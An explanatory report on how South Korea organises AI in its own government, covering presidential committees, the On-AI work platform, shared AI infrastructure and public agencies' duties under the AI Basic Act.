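# South Korea's Digital Platform Government Committee, the National AI Committee and the AI Basic Act

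## The Digital Platform Government Committee and its plan for AI in public services

South Korea began computerising its public administration in 1978, and its government is now among the most digitally advanced in the world. Since 2022 it has divided responsibility for the government's own use of AI among two presidential committees, two ministries and a safety institute, and in December 2024 it added a framework law, the AI Basic Act. President Yoon Suk-yeol launched the first of the new bodies, the Digital Platform Government Committee, on 2 September 2022 to connect government data and services, with AI as one of its tools, though a minor one at first.

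Each ministry had historically built its own information systems. Some, such as the tax and budget systems, were excellent, but the systems did not work well together, according to *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government*, part of a review of Korea by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Yoon's "digital platform government" meant a platform linking all public data, on which the state, companies and citizens could build services together. Under the plan, applicants would submit a document once, at one place, and hear about benefits without having to ask.

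### Two ministries and a committee beside them

The Ministry of the Interior and Safety (the Interior Ministry) is legally responsible for digital government under the Government Organisation Act and the Electronic Government Act of 2001. Legislators have since strengthened the 2001 act. In 2007 they created a council of ministries' chief information officers and required agencies to consult the Interior Ministry before starting any digital project. In 2021 they tasked the ministry with overseeing and supporting public bodies' use of AI and big data.

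The ministry's strongest power is prior consultation, which is meant to stop two agencies from paying for the same system. The OECD lists ranking digital investments, approving projects and ordering outside reviews among the ministry's decision-making powers. The ministry can also provide funding, and it writes a five-year master plan that other public bodies must align their own plans with. It runs the government's data centres. It also manages how ministries are organised and how many officials each may employ, which presumably helps it get reluctant agencies to adopt common standards.

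The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) is responsible for the supply side, which includes networks, the technology industry, and research on new technologies such as AI. Its role is easy to separate from the Interior Ministry's for a 5G network, but harder for a large language model, which the Science Ministry wants Korean firms to build and the Interior Ministry wants officials to use. The two ministers co-chair a council of information officers from central and local government, which gives them a permanent forum for settling this overlap.

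Both ministries also rely on the National Information Society Agency, which began in 1984 as an information technology training centre, to help write digital strategy and carry out projects. The agency appears at almost every stage described below.

The president creates a presidential committee by decree after a Cabinet vote, without needing an Act of the National Assembly. The committee can draw up a plan, convene ministers and outsiders, mediate between ministries and raise obstacles with the president. It cannot act in place of the ministries, which keep their statutory powers and budgets and carry out the committee's plan.

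In April 2022, before President Yoon took office, Ko Jin, who led the transition team's task force on digital platform government, promised a presidential committee that would itself handle implementation, as Bu reported in *A Presidential Committee to Implement a Digital Platform Government*. At the launch, however, Ryu Je-myung, the official who headed the committee's support team, conceded that its legal form was advisory. He said that Yoon did not regard it as merely advisory and had asked members to tell him directly about any barriers, according to Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*. If the committee was meant to work this way, much of its influence depended on the president's interest in it, which is a fragile basis for a ten-year reform.

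### Founding and members

The OECD dates the committee's establishment to 2023, but records from the time point to 2022. According to Lim, in *Ministry of the Interior and Safety and Ministry of Science and ICT*, the two ministries announced on 28 June 2022 that the Cabinet had passed the founding decree, which would take effect on 1 July. The launch also appears in 행정안전부's *일 잘하는 정부, 함께 잘사는 안전한 나라 완성* (2022), the work plan that the Interior Ministry presented to the president that July. Yoon appointed Ko as chairman the same month and gave the other private members their letters of appointment at the ceremony on 2 September. The OECD's date may come from the publication of the committee's main strategy in 2023.

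The decree allowed up to 30 members. Yoon filled 23 seats, appointing 19 people from outside government to two-year terms. The other four seats went automatically to the ministers of finance, science and the interior, and to the chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. English accounts often loosely call these officials "four ministers".

The private members worked in six subcommittees: AI and data, infrastructure, services, working methods, industrial ecosystem, and information protection. Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today* gives the full list of members, which leans heavily towards industry. Ha Jung-woo, head of the AI lab at the internet company Naver, chaired the subcommittee on AI and data, whose members included people from Kakao Healthcare and the telecoms company KT. The infrastructure subcommittee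 included executives from the cloud firm Bespin Global and the business software firm Duzon Bizon. Professors of public administration and the head of a consumer federation sat on other subcommittees. This brought technical knowledge into government quickly, but it also involved possible suppliers while the government was working out what to buy. Naver's cloud company later became one of the two main suppliers of AI to civil servants.

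Ko told reporters at the launch that the committee would "plan, coordinate, and evaluate major projects" and report to the Cabinet every quarter. He named four main tasks: building the platform's infrastructure, opening up data, using AI and data to change how officials work, and keeping the platform safe enough for people to trust.

### The 2023 plan and whose money it was

The committee and the ministries spent seven months preparing the plan for realising the Digital Platform Government, which they published in April 2023. It covered the integration of government systems, new infrastructure, and a set of projects in data and AI. At the end of May the committee reorganised itself around the plan, setting up 16 task forces, one for each project that citizens or businesses were likely to notice soon. These projects included benefit notifications, the end of paper attachments, digital twins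 (computer models of real places) and very large AI models. The responsible ministries still carried out the work. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Platform Government, Committee Operation Transitions to TF System*, the task forces were to monitor that work and quickly settle disagreements between ministries and between government and companies.

The budget followed the same division. In September 2023, on its first anniversary, the committee announced that spending on the digital platform government would reach 926.2 billion won in 2024, roughly 700 million US dollars at the time. This was 507 billion won more than in 2023, an increase of 121 per cent. The total combined related lines in the ministries' own budgets and was not the committee's budget. Twenty ministries, including the Interior and Science Ministries, had requested projects worth 1.4 trillion won, which a review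 cut to the announced figure. It was still a draft that the National Assembly had to approve.

AI took a little over one per cent of the 2024 budget. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation* opens with a figure of 10 billion won for very large AI models but gives 11 billion in its itemised list. The first figure is probably rounded, since the article couples it with a digital twin project that did cost 10 billion. Much more went to infrastructure, including 75.8 billion for moving old government systems to the cloud, the largest single item, and 20.5 billion for mobile identity cards. The AI money was for helping public bodies build services on private companies' models, with a target of 100 services, so the committee's AI agenda that year was mostly a plan to subsidise trials.

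According to the OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, agencies that wanted to go further had to pay from their general budgets or apply to the Information and Communication Promotion Fund, a central fund for digital projects with no money reserved for AI.

### A language model for officials

One of the 16 projects is documented from its first meeting to working software. On 5 June 2023 the committee convened a task force on a government-exclusive "super-large AI". "Super-large AI" is the usual Korean policy term for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The committee wanted to give officials one that could work with internal documents. The task force was to find ways to connect private AI infrastructure to a separate, secure area where the models could learn from government data and use it.

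The committee proposed the task force and supplied its chair, Naver's Ha Jung-woo. Experts from KT, SK Telecom and Kakao also joined, so Korea's main developers of large AI models were all represented, along with the Science and Interior ministries and the National Information Society Agency. At the first meeting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Platform Government Committee Holds 'Supermassive Public AI TF Meeting'*, the Science Ministry described its support schemes for companies using large models and some early uses in the public sector. The Interior Ministry announced a pilot of AI support for administrative work, to be developed with private firms.

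The first product was a set of guidelines on adopting large-scale AI in the public sector, which came out in April 2024. Ko had promised technical and operational guidelines in September 2023. Their advice to agencies was to put private-sector cloud and AI products first and to work with companies. In 2025 the committee issued version 2.0, which added procedures and worked cases for agencies bringing in generative AI. The OECD describes the country's policies on the secure use of AI in government, especially generative AI, as non-binding. The Interior Ministry had published its own guide to ChatGPT for civil servants in 2023, and the National Intelligence Service had its own security guidelines.

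While the committee wrote guidance, agencies built useful AI tools but kept to the old pattern of each having its own system. The patent office got an assistant for its examiners, and the labour ministry got one for its inspectors. A tool for drafting procurement documents, part of a 1.7 billion won project, cut preparation time by 70 per cent. Many such projects were still proofs of concept in March 2025, when Yoo Jae-sin of the National Information Society Agency described them to other governments at a meeting in Singapore (Thian, *GovMesh Digest*).

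### The common infrastructure

Yoo's agency was by then preparing the alternative, the pan-government AI common infrastructure: one set of models, computing power and training data that any central or local agency can use. Leadership had moved from the committee to the Interior Ministry, which ran the project with the National Information Society Agency. Two companies supplied the platforms, Samsung SDS with its product Fabrix and Naver Cloud with a government edition of Clova Studio. Building started in May 2025, and a pilot chat service on the government's internal network followed in November. (National AI strategy had meanwhile passed to another presidential body, the National AI Committee, whose successor gained an explicit power to coordinate AI projects between ministries in September 2025, as Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) sets out.)

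The funding differs from that of an ordinary government system. In Yoo's account, the state provides the physical site, private cloud companies run their services inside it, and agencies pay a subscription fee, based on use, for the processors and AI platforms. An agency can therefore try a model without buying hardware, though a popular tool will have a higher annual cost.

한 (2026), in *범정부 AI 공통기반, 챗봇 넘어 에이전트로…최신 민간 모델 품는다*, reports that the first phase delivered two shared services, one that searches for related information and one that drafts documents. About 30 generative models of various kinds supported these services, along with 126,000 examples for training models to follow instructions and 30,000 for testing them. Agencies could also use 13 shared collections of laws, regulations, press material and research, which a model searches before it answers.

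In August 2026 the National Information Society Agency put a second phase out to tender for 6.6 billion won, with 180 days to complete it. The winner has to work with Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud and add, among other things, an AI agent that checks an official's draft against statutes, administrative rules and local ordinances. It must also build a "gateway" through which the government can choose and manage private models itself, rather than depend on those the two platforms include, and connect the closed administrative network to outside data. The connection gives the models recent material they would otherwise miss, but it also creates a way into a network that had been closed for security, so the tender calls for log analysis and threat detection on both sides. An amended law on AI and data-based administration, in force since 28 August 2026, gives agencies' use of the shared system a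 firmer legal basis.

It is less clear whose models officials are using. Yoo said in 2025 that, under the intelligence service's guidelines, departments could use only South Korean language models and platforms. In October 2026 the Science Ministry gave a member of the National Assembly a list of the language models on the common infrastructure. 서 (2026), in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*, counted seven foreign models out of 11, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS is on both platforms, so there are ten different models, six of them foreign. The foreign models come from Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, or build on Google's work. The four Korean ones are from Samsung, Naver, LG and the start-up Upstage.

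The intelligence service may have relaxed its rule, or Yoo may have stated it too broadly. Agencies can install an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS on their own machines, which eases part of the security concern because no document has to leave the country. Using foreign models this way still doesn't serve the industrial aim of giving Korean developers a home market. People in the industry told 서 that Korean models would be preferable but could not replace the foreign ones immediately.

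### On-AI

The part of this that most officials see is On-AI, the Interior Ministry's work platform for the civil service. It combines AI with collaboration tools on the secure internal network. Officials can use it to write up minutes, draft reports, search and summarise files, or report to a superior from a phone. The same two companies, Samsung SDS and Naver, supply it and compete for each ministry's business, according to 강 (2026), in *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*.

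By 2026 the Interior Ministry had made AI in public services its own programme. Hwang Kyu-cheol, head of the ministry's AI Government Office, gave a talk about redesigning public services and officials' work around AI, as 강 (2026) reported in *[정보통신 미래모임] “행정 전면 AI로 재설계”…'AI 민주정부' 속도*. A support centre for public AI projects opened in April to back a government-wide list of 30 core tasks and 12 seed projects, as 최 (2026) described in *[2026 공공AI 박람회] 〈중〉 AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로*. In August the ministry took a strategy to the Cabinet that promised round-the-clock AI advice for citizens with questions or complaints, and an online platform where they could propose and debate policy, according to 최 (2026), in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화*.

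On 9 July 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced that 47 central agencies would have On-AI by the end of the year, as 안 (2026) reported in *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입*. Nine agencies had it on 21 July, and 25 had it by 13 October, according to 서울신문's *보고서에 회의록 정리까지”…‘AI 동료’에 공직사회 확 달라졌다* (2026). The ministry had added 16 agencies in 12 weeks and had 11 weeks left to add the other 22, so it had to work about 50% faster to meet the target.

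Installing the platform is easier than getting officials to use it. In October, 이데일리's *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026) reported that the average weekly access rate among Interior Ministry staff was around 40 per cent, citing figures the ministry gave to the lawmaker Kim Seon-min. The ministry is in charge of the platform, so one would expect use to be highest there. An access rate is a crude measure because it counts the people who open the system but not how much work they do with it. An official who drafts one long report a week with it may gain more than a colleague who opens it every morning. Still, three years after the task force first met, most of the ministry's staff were not opening the project's main product in a typical week.

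## How national AI strategy passed to the National AI Committee and its successor

President Yoon set up a second presidential committee, the National AI Committee, while the Digital Platform Government Committee was still writing guidance for officials on language models. He announced the new committee in April 2024 and opened it on 26 September at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years earlier.

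Yoon chaired the new committee. *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) gives it 43 members including Yoon: 30 from outside government, ten government members of ministerial rank, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. The law firm Shin & Kim puts the membership at 45, which is probably the number of seats available.

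The committee's job was to set the main direction of AI policy, including research and investment strategy, data centres, and rules that needed changing. The government's own use of AI was a small part of this. One of the five subcommittees covered it along with industry, and none of the four presentations at the first meeting was about public services. Science Minister Yoo Sang-im outlined the national AI strategy, and the other speakers covered the committee's mission, private investment and AI in industry.

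The strategy set an ambitious target of 95 per cent AI adoption in the public sector by 2030, though the presidential office's account of the launch omits it. How hard the target is to reach depends on what counts as adoption. If one chatbot per agency is enough, a government can get close to 95 per cent without changing much about how officials work.

An agenda paper from the committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025, gives an idea of how it operated. The science minister tabled the ministry's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan to buy computing power, develop a world-class model, recruit researchers and run lead projects. The ministry wrote the plan, and the committee's role was to approve it. By then the National Assembly had impeached Yoon over his declaration of martial law, so the committee had lost the chairman whose personal authority was supposed to drive it.

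### Where the two committees overlapped

For about a year, at least on paper, South Korea had two presidential committees concerned with how public agencies used AI. The Digital Platform Government Committee had the larger documented staff structure. *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government* (Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government, 2023) shows an implementation team with bureaus for policy planning, service innovation, and platforms and data.

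| | Digital Platform Government Committee | National AI Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Government data and services, with AI as one tool | AI in the whole economy and the state |
| Legal basis | Presidential decree of 2022 | Presidential decree of 2024 |
| Chair | Ko Jin, from outside government | The president |
| Members | Up to 30; 23 at launch | 45 |
| Ministers | Finance, science and interior, plus the head of the privacy regulator | Ten members of ministerial rank |
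| Secretariat | Implementation team with three bureaus | Support team, with a presidential secretary as the committee's secretary |
| Budget power | Announced a combined total; ministries held the money | Set investment strategy; ministries held the money |

The science minister took part in both committees. The interior minister probably did too, since Shin & Kim do not list the Interior Ministry among the new members of the AI committee's successor in 2025.

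Both committees worked on public agencies' adoption of AI, including bringing private companies' models into government and deciding what data those models could use. An agency that built a service with the Digital Platform Government Committee's subsidy would presumably also have counted towards the National AI Committee's 95 per cent target. They overlapped less on infrastructure, where the Digital Platform Government Committee wanted to move government systems to the cloud and the National AI Committee wanted processors on which Korean companies and researchers could train models.

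The two committees had no known joint project or agreement on how to divide their work. The link between them was Ko Jin, the former chairman of the Digital Platform Government Committee, who became head of the National AI Committee's subcommittee on industry and the public sector. He knew what the older committee had planned and could avoid repeating it, but this link would last only as long as he stayed.

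### The National AI Strategy Committee

Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 presidential election after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon. He had promised to strengthen the AI committee and lead AI policy himself. His Cabinet approved a replacement for the committee on 2 September, as MLex reported in *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025). Presidential Decree No. 35735 created the new body, the National AI Strategy Committee, two days later, and the committee launched on 8 September. Some English sources call it the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy.

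According to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*, the decree repealed the National AI Committee's regulations and ended its members' terms, but kept its past decisions valid. The support team kept its work and budget under a new name. The prime minister and the science minister countersigned the decree.

The president remained in the chair. The number of members rose from 45 to 50 and the number of vice chairs from one to three, with the vice chair from the private sector now working full time. The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour, and small business joined. More important were the matters on which the committee could now deliberate and decide:

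- the national vision and long-term strategy for AI
- coordination of AI policies and projects between ministries
- checks on whether ministries had carried out those policies, and how well

Shin & Kim describe the old committee as mainly advisory and expect the new one to act as a control tower, the usual Korean term for a body that directs others. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the old committee also passed formal resolutions on ministries' plans. But it lacked an explicit role after the vote if two ministries duplicated each other's work or one of them did nothing.

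The decree also created a council of chief AI officers. Each ministry on the committee names its vice minister as chief AI officer, and local governments name officials at the level of vice mayor. The president picks the council's chair from the committee's members, and his senior secretary for AI ran the meetings that discussed the first national plan. The council may prove to be the most useful part of the reform, because vice ministers can go back to their ministries and give instructions, while a committee of 50 can't work through the details of a shared database.

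The National AI Strategy Committee's full-time vice chair in September 2026 was Ha Jung-woo, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*. Ha, formerly of Naver, had led the Digital Platform Government Committee's work on AI.

### What became of the Digital Platform Government Committee

It is unclear whether or when the government formally dissolved the Digital Platform Government Committee. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the transfer rules in Decree 35735 cover only the old National AI Committee and its support team, so they are not evidence that the Strategy Committee absorbed the Digital Platform Government Committee.

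The committee was still active in 2025, when it issued the second version of its guidelines. By February 2026, the Strategy Committee was describing that committee's work as something it had inherited. In the AI Action Plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), it called for quick action on whichever of the older committee's digital policies were sound, both for continuity and to save time and money. This suggests that the older committee could no longer promote its own plan, but it doesn't prove that the committee had been dissolved. The officials in the three bureaus may have returned to their home ministries, as seconded staff usually do, though this is a guess.

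Most of the committee's work on AI in public services ended up with the Interior Ministry, which had held legal responsibility for digital government all along. President Lee's list of national tasks, published in August 2025, confirmed this. It gave most of the AI tasks to the Science Ministry but made the Interior Ministry responsible for AI in government, as 정솔 of the Korea Institute of Public Administration noted in *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점* (2025). *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, a July 2026 overview by 김돈정, shows the same division, and the Interior Ministry's share includes creating a public-sector market for AI.

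In November 2025 the ministry reorganised itself to match. It gave notice on 6 November that its digital government office would become the AI Government Office and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector, Asia Economy reported. The minister, Yun Ho-jung, described this as a further step from e-government to digital government to AI government. The office had been called the e-government bureau until 2020 and the digital government bureau until 2024, when it became the Digital Government Innovation Office. The wider reorganisation added three sections to the ministry but no staff, so the office gained a clearer mandate but not obviously more people to carry it out.

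Responsibility for joining up data, the Digital Platform Government Committee's original purpose, is now spread across more bodies. The Interior Ministry still handles public data. In February 2026 the Cabinet made the head of the new Ministry of Data and Statistics the national chief data officer. By August the prime minister's Office for Government Policy Coordination was planning to connect data policy across government through a meeting of ministers that the prime minister chairs, according to 정 (2026), in *12년만의 업무보고 국무조정실 "국정운영 플랫폼으로 자리매김*.

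### The AI Action Plan

The Strategy Committee's main product so far is the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development* that the committee aimed at its launch to finish the plan by November 2025. It had a draft by then, after about 100 meetings in three months, and briefed 330 institutions and organisations in December. The committee approved the final version in late February 2026. Lee Jin-ho of DigitalToday reported that the Action Plan also serves as the statutory plan under the AI Basic Act.

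The plan has 99 action items divided into 326 "policy recommendations". Although they are called recommendations, almost all have a responsible ministry and a deadline. The Science Ministry leads on 121, or 37 per cent, the Education Ministry on 32, the Industry Ministry on 31 and the Interior Ministry on 25. The Strategy Committee gave itself nine. Ministries had to complete 81 by the end of March 2026, a few weeks after the final vote, and another 185 by the end of the year.

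Fifteen of the 99 items concern AI in the public sector, and the Interior Ministry leads or co-leads ten of them. Its small share of the whole plan therefore understates its role in public-sector AI.

| Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the pan-government AI common infrastructure | Interior Ministry, with the Science Ministry | End of 2026 |
| Move all official documents to cloud storage where AI can use them | Interior and Science ministries | End of 2026 |
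| Plan a phased move of government systems to private clouds | Interior Ministry, with the Science Ministry, intelligence service and budget ministry | End of 2026 |
| Write ethics standards for AI in public bodies | Interior Ministry, with the Science Ministry and privacy regulator | June 2026 |
| Design impact assessments for public-sector AI | Interior Ministry | End of 2026 |
| Reward officials who try AI, and protect them from audit penalties | Interior Ministry, personnel ministry and state auditor | June 2026 |
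| Plan a single AI platform for citizens' requests and complaints | Interior Ministry | September 2026 |
| Prepare the legal changes for wider publication of court judgments | Justice Ministry, with the courts | March 2026 |
| Show a prototype of AI tutors and school administration tools | Education Ministry | End of 2027 |
| Create a system for scoring ministries' AI policies | Strategy Committee | June 2026 |
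| Redesign procurement, technical recruitment and the running of government systems | Strategy Committee | June 2026 |

Much of this continues the digital platform government under another name. The AI Action Plan has 12 principles for public services, including a single login for every government service, benefits that arrive without an application, and an end to asking people for documents the state already holds. Yoon's committee promised something close to the last two in 2022. The plan also introduces new requirements. The most senior official responsible for a service must try it in person before deciding to release it, and the public must be able to see how fast its pages load and how often it breaks down.

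The committee kept the hardest problem, how the government buys and runs IT systems, for itself. It found that any government IT project above 30 billion won takes at least three and a half years, including planning and feasibility reviews, and that several generations of AI models are replaced in that time. Contractors and subcontractors build the systems, often with short-term staff, and the companies that run them change periodically, so eventually nobody remembers why a system was built the way it was. The committee therefore set out to design a new form of procurement, bring in technical leaders from the private sector, and let the same people develop and run a system.

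It cited Britain's Government Digital Service, a central team that builds and oversees digital services, as an example of reform. By June 2026 South Korea was planning a task force on the British model to build public AI services quickly, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 공공 AX-SW시장 윈윈 이끄는 '한국판 GDS' 조직 필요*.

The committee also found that responsibility for data was divided among several laws and four committees, two of them for settling disputes, and blamed the lack of a single body in control. It planned to define the roles of a national chief technology officer, chief AI officer and chief data officer by June 2026, and to have bills sent to the National Assembly by the end of the year. Until the law changes, the science minister, who is also a deputy prime minister, is to run the technology officer system. President Lee had separately ordered the committee to redesign the government's information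 systems after the data centre fire of September 2025, and it responded with *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). Within its first six months, the committee had taken on a large part of the reform of government IT, although it was created to set strategy.

### How the committee gets ministries to act

The Strategy Committee can assign tasks, but ministries still employ the staff and hold the money. The committee plans to put pressure on ministries by scoring their results on AI. From 2027, these scores are to count in the government's annual performance evaluation and in decisions on AI budgets and research funding. The annual evaluation already affects bonuses and promotions, so the committee considers it the strongest influence on how ministries behave. Linking scores to funding would also give the committee some influence over spending, which neither of Yoon's committees had. For most of the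 plan's first year, though, ministries faced little consequence beyond embarrassment for missing a deadline.

In its first progress check, covering the first quarter of 2026, the committee found 288 of the 326 recommendations, or 88 per cent, on schedule, according to Asia Economy's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*. The 31 lead ministries assessed their own progress, and experts in the committee's 13 subcommittees then reviewed the work.

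However, the figure covers the whole plan, including 245 recommendations that were not yet due. A recommendation not due until December can easily count as on schedule. Ministries could have met anywhere from 43 to all 81 of the March deadlines, depending on how many of the 38 late recommendations were due that month. The number of March deadlines met would have been a better test of the committee's new powers.

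## What the AI Basic Act and the AI Safety Institute mean for public agencies

The presidential committees could issue plans and guidelines, but only the National Assembly could impose binding duties. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers public agencies, but in fewer cases than its wording suggests. An agency has duties when it provides an AI product or service to others. When it uses AI to make its own decisions, the Science Ministry normally treats it as a "user", and most duties fall on the company that supplied the system.

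The Science Ministry had asked the National Information Society Agency to draft the law, but an earlier bill lapsed in 2024 after objections from civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission. In the next Assembly, a committee merged 19 bills into one. According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the merged bill first and fixing any gaps by amendment. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the National AI Strategy Committee, had campaigned for changes to the Act.

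### The main provisions

Much of the Act concerns promoting the AI industry and setting up institutions. Article 6 requires a basic plan on AI every three years, and the AI Action Plan legally serves as that plan. Article 7 provides for a national committee. In the amended version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists as Act No. 21311, this is the National AI Strategy Committee, which began under a presidential decree and now has a statutory basis. Article 12 provides for the AI Safety Institute.

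The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, which Article 2(4) defines as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed areas. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, shows that these areas include public bodies' decisions that affect people, such as whether someone qualifies for a public service or what they must pay for it. They also include police analysis of biometric data, school assessments, drinking water and transport. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Korean law doesn't ban any use of AI outright.

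Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and to label what generative AI produces. The enforcement decree lets them give the advance notice in a contract, a manual, an on-screen message or a sign on the premises.

The science minister can order an operator to correct or suspend a system, and fines go up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). These powers are largely on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year on fines, so none will be imposed before 22 January 2027. Until then, it investigates only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

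### When an agency is an operator

Article 2(7) puts the duties on "AI business operators", which can include government agencies, local authorities and public institutions. A development operator develops AI and provides it to others. A use operator uses that AI to provide products or services. Anyone who receives an AI product or service is a user.

The Science Ministry reads the definition of a use operator more narrowly than its wording, which seems to cover a ministry that buys an AI system and runs a public service with it. In its guideline on high-impact AI, written with the National Information Society Agency, the Science Ministry stresses the act of providing AI. It excludes organisations that use AI internally to develop their own products or services, and those that pass on only the results of using it. The Science Ministry wanted to avoid regulating every business that uses AI,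 and agencies benefit from the same exemption.

| What the agency does | Probable status under the guideline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buys an AI system and uses it for its own decisions | User | The supplier has the duties |
| Builds a system and uses it only internally | Not an operator, because it provides AI to nobody | No duties under Articles 31 to 35 |
| Offers the public a chatbot | Operator | It must disclose and label generative AI; more duties apply if the system is high-impact |
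| Develops a system and supplies it to other agencies | Operator | It owes the duties to the agencies that receive it |

The last two rows are less certain than they look. The definition covers public bodies engaged in business related to the AI industry, and a ministry that offers a free chatbot could argue that it isn't engaged in business. The pan-government AI common infrastructure is also hard to classify. Its two suppliers are presumably operators and an agency that subscribes is a user, but the Interior Ministry may also be an operator because it runs the service.

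Agencies shouldn't rely too heavily on their status as users, because the guideline doesn't bind the courts. Park argues that "by using AI" most naturally describes an organisation that uses AI in its work, and that legislators probably meant this, since they modelled the law on the European one. If a court agreed, many agencies would become operators without changing what they do.

### A welfare benefit decided by AI

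Yang Seung-yub (2025) argues in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that the main legal problem with AI in welfare is deciding who receives support. South Korea already has a social security information system and another system that looks for people in need who have not applied. Both draw on records of property and economic activity, potentially including unpaid phone bills, so an AI that used these records would affect privacy as well as income.

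The Act's wording puts the city's system in a high-impact area, but the guideline narrows that area to certain fully automated public services. If an official reviews each case, the system probably isn't high-impact, and Articles 34 and 35 no longer apply. A lot then depends on how carefully officials review cases. An official with hundreds of files who accepts every recommendation would produce almost the same results as full automation, but with fewer legal safeguards.

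If the system is fully automated and a company both developed and sold it, the duties are as follows.

| Duty | Who bears it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Review in advance whether the system is high-impact (Art. 33) | Company | The company itself; the science minister confirms if asked |
| Give notice that the product runs on AI (Art. 31) | Company, towards the city | Science Ministry |
| Plan for and manage risks (Art. 34) | Company | Science Ministry |
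| Explain results, main criteria and training data, as far as technically feasible (Art. 34) | Company | Science Ministry |
| Protect users (Art. 34) | Company, mainly for the city | Science Ministry |
| Arrange human oversight and keep records (Art. 34) | Company | Science Ministry |
| Try to assess the effect on fundamental rights (Art. 35) | Company | No order or fine if it doesn't |
| Give priority to products with an impact assessment (Art. 35) | City | No order or fine if it doesn't |
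| Assess the impact of its own use of AI, from 28 February 2027 (a separate law on AI in public administration) | City | The Interior Ministry is designing the assessment |

If another firm resells the system, the guideline on operators' duties requires both the developer and the reseller to manage risk but splits some of the other work between them. The developer prepares the grounds for explaining results and an overview of the training data, while the reseller writes and carries out the explanation policy.

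Most of the table does not cover the applicant. The Science Ministry interprets the Act to mean that the city is the user and a person whose benefit the system refuses is only an "affected person". The impact assessment is the only duty in the Act meant for affected people, and companies only have to try to carry it out. In its guideline, the ministry recommends considering affected people when protecting users, but Park finds no basis for this in the statute. The ministry also asks suppliers to try to compensate users after an incident, which here would mean compensating the city rather than a family that lost its income.

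The duty of human oversight also falls on the wrong party. The company must provide ways to detect errors and stop the system, inspect it regularly and train people. But it is the city's staff who see the cases and could notice that the system is refusing everyone with an irregular income. The European law makes the organisation using the system responsible for oversight during use.

The gap could be larger if a city built its own system, because probably nobody would then have the duties in Article 34. There would be no supplier, and under the guideline the city would probably not be an operator, since it uses the system itself and gives applicants only the result.

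### The separate law on AI in public administration

The Assembly closed part of this gap on 29 January 2026, a week after the AI Basic Act took effect, by reworking an older law on data-driven administration. The reworked law is often called the Public AI Act, as in MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use* (2026). It gave the common infrastructure a stronger legal basis in August 2026, and it also authorises agencies to use AI in making policy and decisions. Article 32 requires public bodies to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027. The duty therefore falls on the organisation that knows how it will use the system, whereas a supplier assessing impact under the AI Basic Act may have to guess.

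The Interior Ministry has also issued a rule on keeping and publishing lists of services that use AI, as 강 (2026) reported in *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도*. Public lists would help applicants find out whether AI played any part in a decision, which is hard to challenge without knowing that.

A week before the law took effect, 헤럴드경제's *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?* (2026) called the law's procedures for explanation, objection and human re-examination inadequate. At an administrative law society meeting on 1 September, a speaker argued that the government must be able to explain decisions involving AI and that people must be able to object to them (박, 2026, *“공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야”*). By then, the government was planning AI agents that would offer welfare to people who had not applied for it.

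Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2024). The welfare applicant may not be able to use these rights, however, because automatic decisions by administrative agencies come under separate administrative law.

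### Rules that do not bind agencies

The guidelines on officials' everyday use of AI are much less binding. An agency faces no fine under the AI Basic Act for ignoring ethics standards or the Digital Platform Government Committee's guidelines on large AI models.

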